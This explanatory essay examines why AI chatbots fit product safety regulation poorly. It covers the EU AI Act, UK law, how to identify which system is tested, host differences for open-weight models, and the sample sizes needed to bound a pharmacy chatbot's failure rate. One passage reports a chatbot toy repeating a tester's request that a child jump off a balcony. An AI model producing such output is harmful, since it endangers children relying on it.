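# Why AI systems are hard to treat as stable products: adaptation, fine-tuning and unpredictable deployment contexts

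## How product safety rules work, and why AI fits them badly

Product safety law sets out what a company must do before it sells a product to the public, and what it must do if the product later proves dangerous. In Britain and the European Union it covers toys, kettles, power tools and most other household products, with stricter rules for medicines, cars and aircraft. These rules developed around manufactured objects, where a company designs a machine, tests it, and makes thousands more like it.

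Lawmakers have since applied the same approach to artificial intelligence, most fully in the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The approach fits AI poorly because a company can alter an AI system overnight for every user at once, its business customers can alter it again, and people use it in ways that neither had in mind. This undermines some steps of a safety assessment more than others, and the steps are easiest to see in a product that suits them.

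### A dishwasher, from design to recall

Dishwashers and air fryers sold in Britain fall under *The Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016*, which cover equipment that runs on between 50 and 1,000 volts of alternating current. A machine must protect people from injury through direct or indirect contact, must not produce dangerous temperatures or arcs, must have insulation that suits foreseeable conditions, and must stay safe under a foreseeable overload. It has to meet these requirements only when its owner uses it for its intended purpose and maintains it adequately. The regulations also define "risk" narrowly, to cover what could arise from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The drafters assumed that everyone knows how people will use the equipment, which is a safe assumption for dishwashers.

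Next the manufacturer has to show that its design meets the requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. The manufacturer compiles a technical file with drawings, a risk analysis, design calculations and test reports, and in practice a laboratory will have tested one unit or a few. The process is easier if the machine complies with a designated standard (a published technical specification that the government has recognised), because the authorities then presume that it meets the safety objectives, as the guidance site Business Companion explains. A report on a few units can cover a hundred thousand machines only because they are all built the same way.

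The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity on its "sole responsibility" and puts a CE or UKCA mark on every machine. One declaration covers the product model, and the manufacturer keeps it with the technical file for ten years. This makes sense where one company controls the machine's design and knows the machine better than anyone else.

A manufacturer that makes equipment in series needs production control procedures to keep each unit consistent with the one that was tested. These procedures must take account of changes in the design and in the relevant standards. The regulations therefore allow for change, but only for changes that pass through the factory, where the manufacturer can anticipate them.

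Market surveillance begins once dishwashers are on sale and in use. Where the risks warrant it, the manufacturer tests samples of machines already on the market, investigates complaints and keeps a register of them. Public authorities can demand the technical file and order sales to stop. Tests on a dishwasher from a shop are good evidence about the ones in people's homes because, apart from wear, a dishwasher does not change after sale.

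If the manufacturer has reason to believe that its machines do not conform, it must immediately put them right, withdraw them or recall them. Under *The Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016*, withdrawal stops machines in the supply chain from reaching buyers, and recall gets them back from people who already own them. A design fault in one machine is present in every machine of its type, so each carries a type, batch or serial number that lets the manufacturer identify the others.

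### Declaring a product safe, or getting a licence for it

A dishwasher can go on sale without any official checking it first. The state enforces the rules afterwards through inspections and penalties of up to two years in prison, though a company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to comply. A medicine's maker, by contrast, must persuade a regulator to authorise it before it goes on sale. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* prohibit anyone from selling a medicine without an authorisation or outside the terms of one.

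A demand that companies test chatbots "like air fryers" is therefore much weaker than a demand that they test them "like medicines". The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. If the committee is right about the gaps, a company that releases an advanced model in Britain has fewer product safety duties before launch than one that sells a dishwasher. In September the committee had already announced, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), that it might ask the four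 companies whether firms should decide for themselves which models need independent testing, or whether the law should require testing before release.

In a 2025 House of Lords exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer compared AI with drugs and argued that some uses should need prior approval and others should be banned. The minister agreed that the technology could do good or harm, but wanted to "keep away from the idea that AI services are escaping regulation", since existing rules already apply to many chatbots.

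*UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on 27 November that 52 MPs and peers wanted chatbot toys off the market until someone had shown them to be safe. One toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. No test of wiring or small parts would have caught that. The politicians' demand would in effect apply the medicines rule, proof of safety before sale, to toys, which normally reach shops on the maker's own declaration.

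The *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* lets British ministers write safety requirements for products and their "intangible" components, including software. But a product under the Act must be a tangible item, as Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) points out. Ministers could therefore use the Act to regulate a language model inside a teddy bear, but the same model on a website is not a product under the Act.

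Licensing arguably protects the public better than a seller's own declaration, because someone else judges the evidence before the product can harm anyone. But like the rules for dishwashers, it assumes that the product will stay the same. A medicines authorisation covers a particular preparation on particular terms. A licence for a chatbot would cover the version the regulator examined, and if the company altered it a month later, the evidence would concern a product no longer on sale. Choosing between declaration and licensing settles who judges the evidence and when, but not whether the evidence stays valid.

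### The parts of an AI system

The core of a modern chatbot is an AI model, a mathematical function that a developer has trained on large amounts of data and stores as a long list of numbers called weights. People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes instructions, data sources, tools, filters and an interface.

Suppose a British pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines, and it gets 10,000 questions a day. The chain rents a language model from an AI company and uses it over the internet. Its staff have written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each customer's message. The prompt tells the model to keep to medicines, be brief, and send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. When a customer asks about ibuprofen, the software looks up the chain's own leaflets and gives the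 model the relevant passages along with the question, a technique called retrieval. One tool lets the model check the stock at a nearby branch, and a filter holds back any reply that gives a dose for a baby. Next year the chain may try fine-tuning, which would change the model's own weights by training it further on new examples, perhaps old conversations between customers and pharmacists.

The AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, from a deployer, which uses an AI system in its own business. The AI company is the model's provider. The pharmacy chain is a deployer, and it may well be the system's provider too, because it assembled the chatbot and offers it under its own name. Dishwasher makers don't face this uncertainty about their role.

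### Three kinds of instability

People who call AI "unstable" can mean several things, which are worth separating because a solution to one may not help with the others.

The most obvious problem is that AI systems change over time. The AI company switches to a newer model, someone at the chain rewrites a line of the system prompt, or a colleague replaces an outdated leaflet. A customer who asks the same question on Monday and Friday may then get different advice, and the test report from launch day no longer describes the system in use. Some systems also learn while in use. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) conceded that for such products the risk assessment done before sale might no longer match the product's behaviour. It suggested a fresh assessment after important changes and pointed to the railways, where anyone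 who modifies a certified vehicle must follow a set procedure, with clear criteria for when to involve the authority.

Product safety rules also assume that copies of a product are identical, but chatbots built on the same model can differ. If a rival pharmacy rents the identical model on the same day but writes its own prompt and loads its own leaflets, the two chatbots will give different answers, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. Nor can an inspector simply read the instructions and infer the behaviour. According to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence's *AI and mental health* (2026), the clinical psychologist Til Wykes told a parliamentary hearing that models instructed to behave like therapists succeed only about 45% of the time, no better than generic chatbots and sometimes worse. That is one witness's figure, and people will disagree about what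 counts as success in therapy, but it still suggests that a model may not behave as its system prompt specifies.

Even if nobody changes any part of the system, people will still use it in different settings. The pharmacy's testers typed tidy questions in English during office hours, but its customers write at three in the morning about a feverish toddler, half in Polish, or ask whether they can stop their antidepressants this weekend. The assumption that the product's use is known no longer holds. The same All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence heard that the greatest risks in mental health AI come from systems that fall just outside the legal definition of a medical device, which the public uses as if they were therapists.

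Product law partly accounts for unexpected use. When the minister Madders (2025) explained the new British Act to Parliament, he tied risk to a product's intended purpose and conditions of use, and the European Commission noted that EU machinery rules also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a dishwasher, this adds a few hazards to test for, such as a child climbing on the open door. But nearly every use of a chatbot that will talk about anything is foreseeable, so testers cannot list all the uses they must cover.

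If the AI company promised never to alter a given version of its model, that would address one source of change over time. It would not make the two pharmacies' chatbots alike or help the parent at three in the morning.

### Two arguments against the product label

Lilian Edwards (2022) criticised the draft AI Act in *Expert opinion*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The draft treated the provider of an AI system much as older laws treat the maker of a dishwasher or a toy, placing most duties on the provider at the very start. Edwards thinks this is right for dishwashers and toys, since the maker knows best how to make them safe. But she argues that "AI is not a dishwasher", and that what happens downstream may matter as much as how the provider built the system.

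Edwards gives four reasons why AI fits product safety rules badly. The behaviour and risks of AI products often shift with new data, uses and integrations, so someone has to keep evaluating them. Many parties are also involved in making and supplying them. Edwards imagines a researcher who publishes a training method for free, a start-up that uses it to train a model, a cloud company that builds the model into paid software, and a government department that buys the software to serve the public. The law might class the system as high-risk only when it reaches the department, which may lack access to the training data, technical staff who could alter the model, and the right under its licence to do so.

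AI systems also fit product safety rules badly because one system can have many uses. A developer can sell the same facial recognition system to control entry to a prison or to track shoppers for advertising, and Edwards calls a full evaluation of its risk in the abstract "an impossibility". Finally, an AI system may be only one function within a larger system. Facebook runs moderation, recommendation, advertising and search algorithms side by side, some of which may belong to other companies, so it is hard to say where one product ends and the next begins.

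The criticism about many hands adds that knowledge of an AI system and control over it are split between companies. In the pharmacy case, the AI company knows how it trained the model and the chain knows what customers ask, so neither could write the whole technical file alone. The final AI Act partly addressed this criticism by giving duties to providers of general-purpose models and defining a role for deployers. Edwards's paper calls for duties throughout a system's life, and for the people a system affects to have a say before it enters the market and a right to challenge it afterwards.

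EU law has nonetheless extended its product rules to AI. The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, a 2008 legislative template that the EU built for physical goods. Consumer products that no more specific law covers fall under the General Product Safety Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Article 6, which Eduverse's *The general safety requirement and its assessment* reproduces, lists what an assessor must consider when judging whether a product is safe. The list includes, where the nature of the product requires it, "the evolving, learning and predictive functionalities of the product". The maker of a toy that adapts to its owner therefore has to consider how the toy might behave after months of play, and cannot defend it just by saying it was safe when it left the factory. But the article gives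 no method for assessing that behaviour and no threshold at which learning becomes a safety problem.

In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues mainly that product rules count harms and leave out benefits, and he says little about updates or configurations. The ability that makes a model a good tutor for children also makes it useful to a dangerous criminal. Nobody can remove one use without the other, so policy has to weigh the benefit against the harm. Product regulation provides no forum for doing that. Even if a system has helped a great many people, its developer gets no relief from one person's injury claim. As AI spreads, Leicht expects each affected field to lobby for restrictions against its own narrow harm, until the restrictions smother the general benefit.

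Leicht also argues that autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will break the chain of responsibility from developer to user, particularly when one agent serves many people or works from vague instructions. He thinks product rules miss harms that build up across society. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app was responsible, and a review of each release would have found no reason to block it. Product rules also don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, since it never goes on the market. He would rather regulate inputs: the companies themselves, their transparency, and access to computing power. He accepts that this approach would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that product rules might have prevented.

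The claim about benefits is too broad. It describes the rules for dishwashers fairly well, but a medicines regulator weighs benefit against risk every time it authorises a drug, and regularly approves treatments with severe side effects. Product rules can allow for trade-offs if they are written to do so. But a medicines regulator weighs benefit and risk for a particular disease and a particular group of patients, and Leicht's general-purpose model has no equivalent. His argument is therefore strongest for the most general models and for those that never leave the laboratory. Edwards's approach of following the system downstream looks more useful for the pharmacy chatbot, which has a stated job and an identifiable company behind it.

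### Cars, medicines and ordinary software also change

The dishwasher is arguably too easy an example. Many regulated products change after sale or behave differently from one person to the next, and product law still works for them.

| | What changes | Who changes it | Can anyone predict the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with software updates | The control software | The manufacturer | Mostly, by testing the update against fixed technical requirements |
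| Medicine | The patients and how they take it; the substance stays the same | Doctors and patients | As a rate across a group, from clinical trials; seldom for one patient |
| Ordinary software | Code and settings | The developer, and users within set options | Often, by tracing the code that changed, though bugs still surprise |
| AI system | Weights, instructions, documents, tools, uses | Provider, deployer and users | Roughly at best, until someone tests the new combination |

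The objection is right that product law can cover things that change. Sometimes a change even fixes a safety problem. The European Commission recalls that in 2017 a smartphone maker dealt with dangerous handsets by sending an update that cut their battery capacity to zero, so that owners would stop using them. For vehicles, authorities handle complicated assemblies by approving each component as well as the complete car. According to CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*, a law firm's note on the Commission's handbook to product rules, most updates to ordinary software count as maintenance. A new risk assessment is needed only when an update alters a product's functions, type or performance in ways the original assessment did not anticipate.

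In each of these cases, though, the law can rely on something stable. A car has one manufacturer responsible for every update. A medicine is the same substance in every packet, so a trial on several thousand patients is evidence of how it will affect the next million. A developer can usually read a change to ordinary software and work out which functions it affects. None of this reliably holds for the pharmacy chatbot. Two companies can alter it independently, its composition differs from that of the chatbot at the next pharmacy, and nobody can tell from reading a new set of weights which answers about ibuprofen will change.

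The rows of the table overlap. A car that steers itself contains an AI system, so its maker faces the problems of both. AI systems also differ greatly from one another. A frozen model that does one narrow job, such as spotting fractures in wrist X-rays, behaves much more like the medicine, because the model stays the same while the patients vary, and a well-designed trial can estimate how often it goes wrong. The pharmacy chatbot is less like the medicine, and a general assistant that discusses medicines among many other subjects is even less like it.

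## Defining which AI system is being assessed

Every dishwasher carries a type number, so an inspector can tell which test report applies to it. Chatbots have no agreed equivalent. A model's name identifies only one component of the chatbot, and two companies can run the same model and get measurably different results. Anyone who wants to test a pharmacy chatbot must first decide which parts belong to it, and how to tell whether a chatbot they find next month or on another website is the same one.

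### Where the model ends and the system begins

Laws increasingly give separate duties to companies that supply AI models and companies that supply AI systems, but they seldom say where a model ends and a system begins. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 laws, standards and policy documents, and found about twice as many definitions of systems as of models. Many of the definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings, but by 2024 its definition could cover almost any function that turns inputs into outputs. Under the EU's AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, but this doesn't settle whether a safety filter is part of the model.

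Sun and colleagues define the model narrowly, as the trained weights plus the architecture, which is the exact specification of how to calculate with those weights. If fine-tuning produces a small add-on file of extra weights, that file is also part of the model. The system prompt, the document store and the settings that control randomness are not. Filters are hard to classify because some are simple word lists and others contain trained weights of their own.

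AI companies also don't distinguish consistently between a model and the system built around it. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has published "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still calls its document for Gemini 3 Pro a model card, although it describes product-level safety filtering. A reader who sees that "the model" passed a test may have to look closely to find out whether the filters were on.

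A test of the model alone leaves out whatever the customer builds around it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app that ran on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model could already generate sexual content. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompt, configured the safety limits and designed the interaction. Testing only the model might have shown that it could generate sexual content, but not how regularly the app did so.

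Testing the whole system catches that, but the result applies only to the combination of parts tested, and it can draw attention away from faults in the weights. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, one complaint was about OpenAI's use of personal data in training. OpenAI added disclosures and the service returned, but it never said publicly whether it had removed the data from the model. If it had not, every other system built on those weights had the same problem.

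The wider boundary is better for the pharmacy chatbot, because customers act on the answers of the whole system. The assessment should therefore include the chatbot's leaflets. Otherwise the chatbot could pass and still give a wrong dose because someone had loaded the wrong leaflet. Sun and colleagues leave open whether retrieved documents and an agent's tools always count as part of a system.

### When two systems count as the same

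Once the parties in the chain have decided what the system includes, they need a rule for recognising it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) separates the question of when an updated system is still the same one from the question of when two systems running at once count as the same. The AI Act deals with the first through its rules on substantial modification. Ferrario finds no answer to the second for high-risk systems that no other product law covers. This gap matters when something goes wrong, because an authority that orders a repair to one system has to know which others need it, including copies that resellers have rebranded.

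Ferrario answers this by adapting a philosophical account of artefacts. A system's function is what its designers built it to do, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Its trustworthiness profile is the set of commitments that define what working properly means in a particular setting, such as those on accuracy, fairness and explanations, each with a documented way of checking it. Its trustworthiness level is a single score for how well it meets those commitments at a given moment. An updated system counts as the same system if all three are the same before and after the update. Two systems count as the same at a given time if they match on all three, even if their parts differ.

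One of his cases is a hospital system that gives emergency patients low or high priority. A respiratory disease then breaks out, mostly among older people, and the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The company retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness by age, and starts giving explanations of the form "if this patient were ten years older, the priority would be high". The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the company doesn't oversee. Accuracy holds steady and the company insists nothing important has changed, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

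By Ferrario's criteria, the clinicians are probably right. The function is unchanged, but the fairness constraints and the explanations alter the profile, and the retraining suggests that the level had dropped. It would still be the same system only if the original commitments had provided for these changes and the level had withstood the disturbance. The company has also licensed the system to twelve institutions, which raises the second question of whether evidence from this hospital still applies to the others.

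In the border-control case, a vendor offers two face recognition systems to two airports. Both use the same open-source models and passed the same tests for accuracy, robustness, safety and reliability. System A is faster, and the vendor wants a much higher fee for it. The authorities reply that passengers are queuing anyway, so they consider the two systems the same product. The vendor points to its own index of "system operational adequacy", on which A scores higher.

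Under Ferrario's criteria, whether the two systems are the same depends on the profile. If speed is one of the commitments and A has a higher level, the systems differ. If speed isn't a commitment and everything else matches, they are the same, whatever the vendor's index shows. The criteria don't settle the dispute by themselves, but they turn it into a dispute about a written list. This is an improvement as long as the vendor didn't write the list after the dispute began.

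### Does every small change make a new system?

Requiring equal levels would be far too strict if the level were accuracy to one decimal place, because almost any retraining would create a new system, and an unusual week of patients might too. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, avoids this by having the level move in steps, which he calls plateaus. In his toy example, accuracy is the only commitment, and the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. A fall from 94% to 91% therefore leaves the level at 1.

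The steps solve the problem within a band but recreate it at the edges. In the toy example, a fall from 90.1% to 89.9% makes a new system, while a fall from 89.9% to 70.1% does not. If the pharmacy put its edges at 99% and 95% correct answers, a fall from 99.1% to 98.9% would make a new system because of 20 more wrong answers a day. It would still count as the same system after a fall from 98.9% to 95.1%, which would add 380 wrong answers a day.

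Ferrario (2025) rejects the seemingly more natural rule that two systems are the same if their levels are close enough. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C, and closeness doesn't guarantee this. With a tolerance of one point, five updates that each lose one point would all count as preserving the system, even though it would end up five points worse. This is a good reason for a philosopher to prefer steps, but a regulator can more easily solve the problem by comparing every version with the one originally assessed rather than with its immediate predecessor. Two versions could then each be close to the original without being close to each other, but that does little harm for most regulatory purposes.

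Some other results are odd. Two parcel-sorting machines with different models, accuracy and safety count as identical if their combined levels match. A fitness app that develops a fault and is then restored to its original level counts as a new app, because Ferrario also requires the system to have worked properly throughout. The combined score is a more serious problem, because a medicines chatbot could get worse on doses but better at explaining itself, and stay on its plateau.

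Ferrario lets designers decide how to weight the commitments, but asks them to declare and justify their choice. For medicines advice, a separate minimum for each serious kind of error would be safer. His most practical contribution is the audit checklist at the end of the 2026 paper, which covers the system's intended purpose and exclusions, the metrics and thresholds, and the measured levels, with the date of measurement and the version tested.

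### The same weights on different computers

Some developers publish their models' weights, and any company can then host these models, running them on its own computers and selling access. Because every host of a model starts from the same published weights, comparing hosts is a good way to test whether a model's name is enough to identify a product.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which includes data updated in late October 2026, compares 15 hosts of an open-weight model from OpenAI. The firm tests each host on tool use, expert questions and long documents, and reports the combined score as a percentage of a reference service's score. Ten hosts score between 97% and 104%. The lowest are Together AI at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. A host running the same weights is unlikely to outperform the reference, so the 104% score gives a rough idea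 of the noise, and the two lowest scores are well outside that range.

The ranking changes over time. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes the firm's August 2025 comparison, which ran a mathematics competition 32 times on each host of the same model. Median scores ranged from 93.3% at six hosts to 36.7% at one that sold a compressed version. Together AI was among the best and Amazon among the worst, though Amazon now has the highest score. The tests were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who chose a host on the 2025 results would have reason to check again.

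Two versions of a model can get the same benchmark score and still produce different text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compared the text itself. It collected answers to the same prompts from a hosting service and from a reference copy of the model, and measured how closely the answers matched, position by position. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources, the service is probably running something different from the reference copy. In the summer of 2024, the study checked 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and the output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

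A difference of this kind isn't necessarily a fault. *DiFR* (2025) describes a similar check on five hosts of a small Llama model, using 2,000 prompts with randomness turned off. The results varied substantially, but harmless formatting choices could produce the same signal as a degraded model.

One cause of real degradation is reduced numerical precision. A host can store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed but rounds every number slightly. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 13 full-precision services for OpenAI's model with six that used 8 bits. The 8-bit services scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on a harder one, but quick general-knowledge tests showed no gap. The paper gives both 9.5 and 12.5 points as the widest gap between services, so its figures are best read as approximate. Hosts often sold the 8-bit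 versions under names like "Turbo", from which few customers would infer reduced precision.

Chat templates can do more damage without changing the weights. A template turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model receives, with markers to show who is speaking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On a benchmark of about 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 successful tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM. The software had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued in plain text instead of calling a tool. Empty messages also reached the model as scraps of code, and vLLM discarded some usable calls because their labels had an unexpected format.

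Repairs raised the number to about 1,000. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with a separate component that restricts what the model can write, so part of the quality that customers credited to the model came from the software around it. A pharmacy chatbot with the original fault would talk fluently about ibuprofen but hardly ever check whether it was in stock.

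Serving software can also ignore a customer's settings. Microsoft traced Azure's low score in August 2025 to an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning level and ran everything at medium. Five days after Willison's first report, Azure's score had risen from 80% to 93.3%. Moonshot calls differences between hosts "widespread" in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, and blames incorrect randomness settings for many of the odd results its users reported. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it has an interest in making these claims, but the independent measurements are consistent with them.

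### A configuration record for the pharmacy chatbot

A fuller description might identify a system when its name can't. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) define a hosted model by its version, host, connection protocol, text limit, price, speed, reliability and the time of measurement. Several of them work for a company that directs customers' requests between hosts, and they measured service rather than the quality of answers. Including the time is still useful, because a host can change while every other entry stays the same.

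The pharmacy's record needs less about price and more about content. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry on 1 June | What the pharmacy cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The AI company's version dated 3 March | The weights, and whether that name always leads to them |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text on file | Any instructions the AI company adds |
| Document store | 412 leaflets, with the search settings | Nothing; the chain controls it |
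| Tools | Stock checker, version 2.3 | Nothing on its own side; the template that presents the tool to the model may be hidden |
| Filters | Baby-dose filter, version 5 | Filters the AI company runs |
| Sampling settings | Low randomness, answers up to 300 words | Whether the host applies them |
| Host | The AI company's European service | Numerical precision, serving software and routing between models |

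The chain can use this record to investigate a complaint. If a customer was told on 1 June to take a double dose, staff can rebuild that day's prompt, leaflets and settings and ask the question again, preferably many times because the model's answers vary.

The items in the right-hand column limit how far the chain can vouch for the result. The French government has the same difficulty. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on its platform for comparing language models, reports that the platform cannot verify whether a closed model's answer comes from the model alone or also involves hidden processing, routing or tools, and that some hosts may use lower precision without saying so. The chain could ask the AI company to disclose these items in its contract. It could also save a large set of answers on the day of the assessment and later use the test from Gao, Liang and Guestrin to check whether the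 service still produces similar ones. The test would reveal a change, but not its cause or whether it was dangerous.

### Pinned versions and their retirement

An engineer might reply that this overstates the problem. A model's weights are a fixed file, and anyone who has the file can confirm that it has not changed. Customers who can only use a model through its provider can often choose a pinned version, a dated copy that the provider promises not to alter while it is available.

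The pharmacy should pin the model, because pinning stops the chain from receiving a new model overnight and keeps test results from March relevant in June. But someone who has the model file can check that it hasn't changed, while a renter has to rely on the provider's promise, which may cover only the weights. Kimi K2's developers corrected its template after release, so two hosts with identical weights could behave differently depending on when they had downloaded the other files. A thorough pin would also keep the template, serving software, precision and default settings unchanged, but the chain's leaflets and prompt could still change.

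A version pin also expires when the provider retires that version. Many customers seem reluctant to move before they must. Li and colleagues found that people were still using older Qwen and DeepSeek models in late 2025, after newer versions had come out. They suggest that customers treat a version that has passed their own checks as a stable baseline, though data from a single quarter can't show why people kept using the older models.

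When an AI company switches off a rented model, every customer loses it at once, whereas a discontinued dishwasher keeps working in the kitchens that already have one. The pharmacy chain is left with a test report on a chatbot that nobody can run and a system prompt that its staff wrote to suit the old model. It can no longer reproduce the chatbot behavior behind an old complaint, which may matter if someone was harmed. Pinning therefore replaces many small changes with one large one, at a time the provider chooses. The chain can reduce the disruption by negotiating a long notice period, an overlap in which both versions run, and continued access to the old version for investigations.

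With an open-weight model, the pharmacy chain could keep the model file and move to another host, or run the model itself. This would protect the chain if the model were retired, but it would change the last line of the record. Moonshot's checks for a new host took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. They look for faults in how the host runs the model, so the chain would still have to test the advice about medicines itself.

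## Setting a performance standard and measuring against it

The pharmacy chain can identify which chatbot it is testing from the configuration record. The chain also needs a pass mark, and the pass marks used for dishwashers are a poor guide to setting one.

Many performance standards are physical limits. Suppose the outside of a machine's door must stay below 60°C (an invented figure). A laboratory runs the hottest programme and measures 48°C on the door. The laboratory can learn a lot from that one reading, because cooler programmes will heat the door less, a second run will give nearly the same figure, and the 12-degree margin will cover small differences between machines.

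Nobody can test a chatbot this way. No question corresponds to the hottest programme, so a tester can't check the worst case and infer the rest. A correct answer about ibuprofen for a healthy adult is weak evidence that the model will answer correctly for a pregnant woman with asthma, and it doesn't show how close the model came to getting it wrong. Engineers can still put absolute limits on some components, for instance by preventing the stock checker from placing orders. For the advice itself, a standard can only set a maximum failure rate, meaning the share of uses in a stated population in which the system fails in a defined way.

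### Who decides how much failure is acceptable

Suppose the chain promises that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers will be dangerous. For that promise to mean anything, someone has to choose the population, define "dangerous" and pick the number. Each choice can change the result even if the chatbot stays the same.

If 4,000 of the 10,000 daily questions are about opening hours and stock and the other 6,000 are about medicines, ten dangerous answers a day amount to 1 in 1,000 of all answers, but 1 in 600 of the answers about medicines. Both figures are accurate, and a company that wants to look safe will quote the lower rate.

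The chain's pharmacists might count only wrong doses as failures, or they might also count replies that leave out a warning about alcohol. The standard probably also needs a separate limit on needless refusals, because a chatbot that answered every question with "ask your pharmacist" would never give a dangerous answer but would be useless.

Testing can estimate the failure rate, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is and on what customers would do without the chatbot. Some would ring a pharmacist, who also makes mistakes, and others would guess.

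So far companies have made most of these choices themselves. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the system's provider to declare the level and the metric in its instructions. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions that a developer could answer. They say the Act gives limited operational guidance, and that the difficulty is greatest for a company that builds on someone else's model, because it is responsible for the finished system while much of the technical information it needs as evidence stays with the model's provider.

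Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, and the first it listed was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. The committee focused on the most advanced models, but the pharmacy has a similar problem, since no official has told it how many dangerous answers a day are too many. Ministers should choose that number, but pharmacists are better placed to define what counts as a dangerous answer about ibuprofen.

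### How many tests the pharmacy needs

Suppose the chain tests its chatbot on 3,000 independent, randomly chosen questions of the kind its customers ask, and pharmacists find no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the test may have missed failures by chance.

If the chatbot fails at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, and it is lower still at any higher failure rate. The chain can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The exact upper limit after *n* clean tests is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small.

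| Tests with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Dangerous answers this permits, out of 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 950 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1 million | 1 every 100 days |

A system that passes all 3,000 tests could therefore still give ten dangerous answers a day, or about 3,650 a year. The real number may be much lower, but the tests can't show that.

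Most companies could not do the checking that the bottom row requires. If a pharmacist needs one minute to check an answer, 3,000 answers take 50 hours and 3 million take 50,000 hours, roughly 30 years of one person's working time. The chain could use real questions instead of writing its own, but collecting them would take 300 days, and the AI company might retire the model before then.

Another AI model could do the marking far more cheaply, but its errors would affect the result. If it misses one dangerous answer in five, 3,000 apparently clean tests support an upper limit of about 1.25 dangerous answers in 1,000, or 12 to 13 a day. False alarms are easier to handle because pharmacists can review only the flagged answers.

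One dangerous answer in 3,000 tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 1,000. To bring it back to 1 in 1,000, the chain would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no further failures. It couldn't just correct the leaflet that caused the failure and keep the other 2,999 results, because those came from the chatbot as it was before the correction.

Requiring a perfect score can also mean rejecting good systems. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 answers, a tenth of the limit, would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. A longer test that tolerates a few failures would reject fewer good systems.

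### When 3,000 tests are worth fewer

The table's figures hold only if the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no clue to the result of another. Testers can easily break this condition. Suppose the chain's staff write 100 questions and have a language model rephrase each one 30 times. If the chatbot handles every phrasing of a question in the same way, they have in effect run only 100 tests, and a perfect score supports an upper limit of only about 3% on the rate of dangerous answers, or nearly 300 a day. In practice wording makes some difference, so the 3,000 questions are equivalent to somewhere between 100 and 3,000 independent tests.

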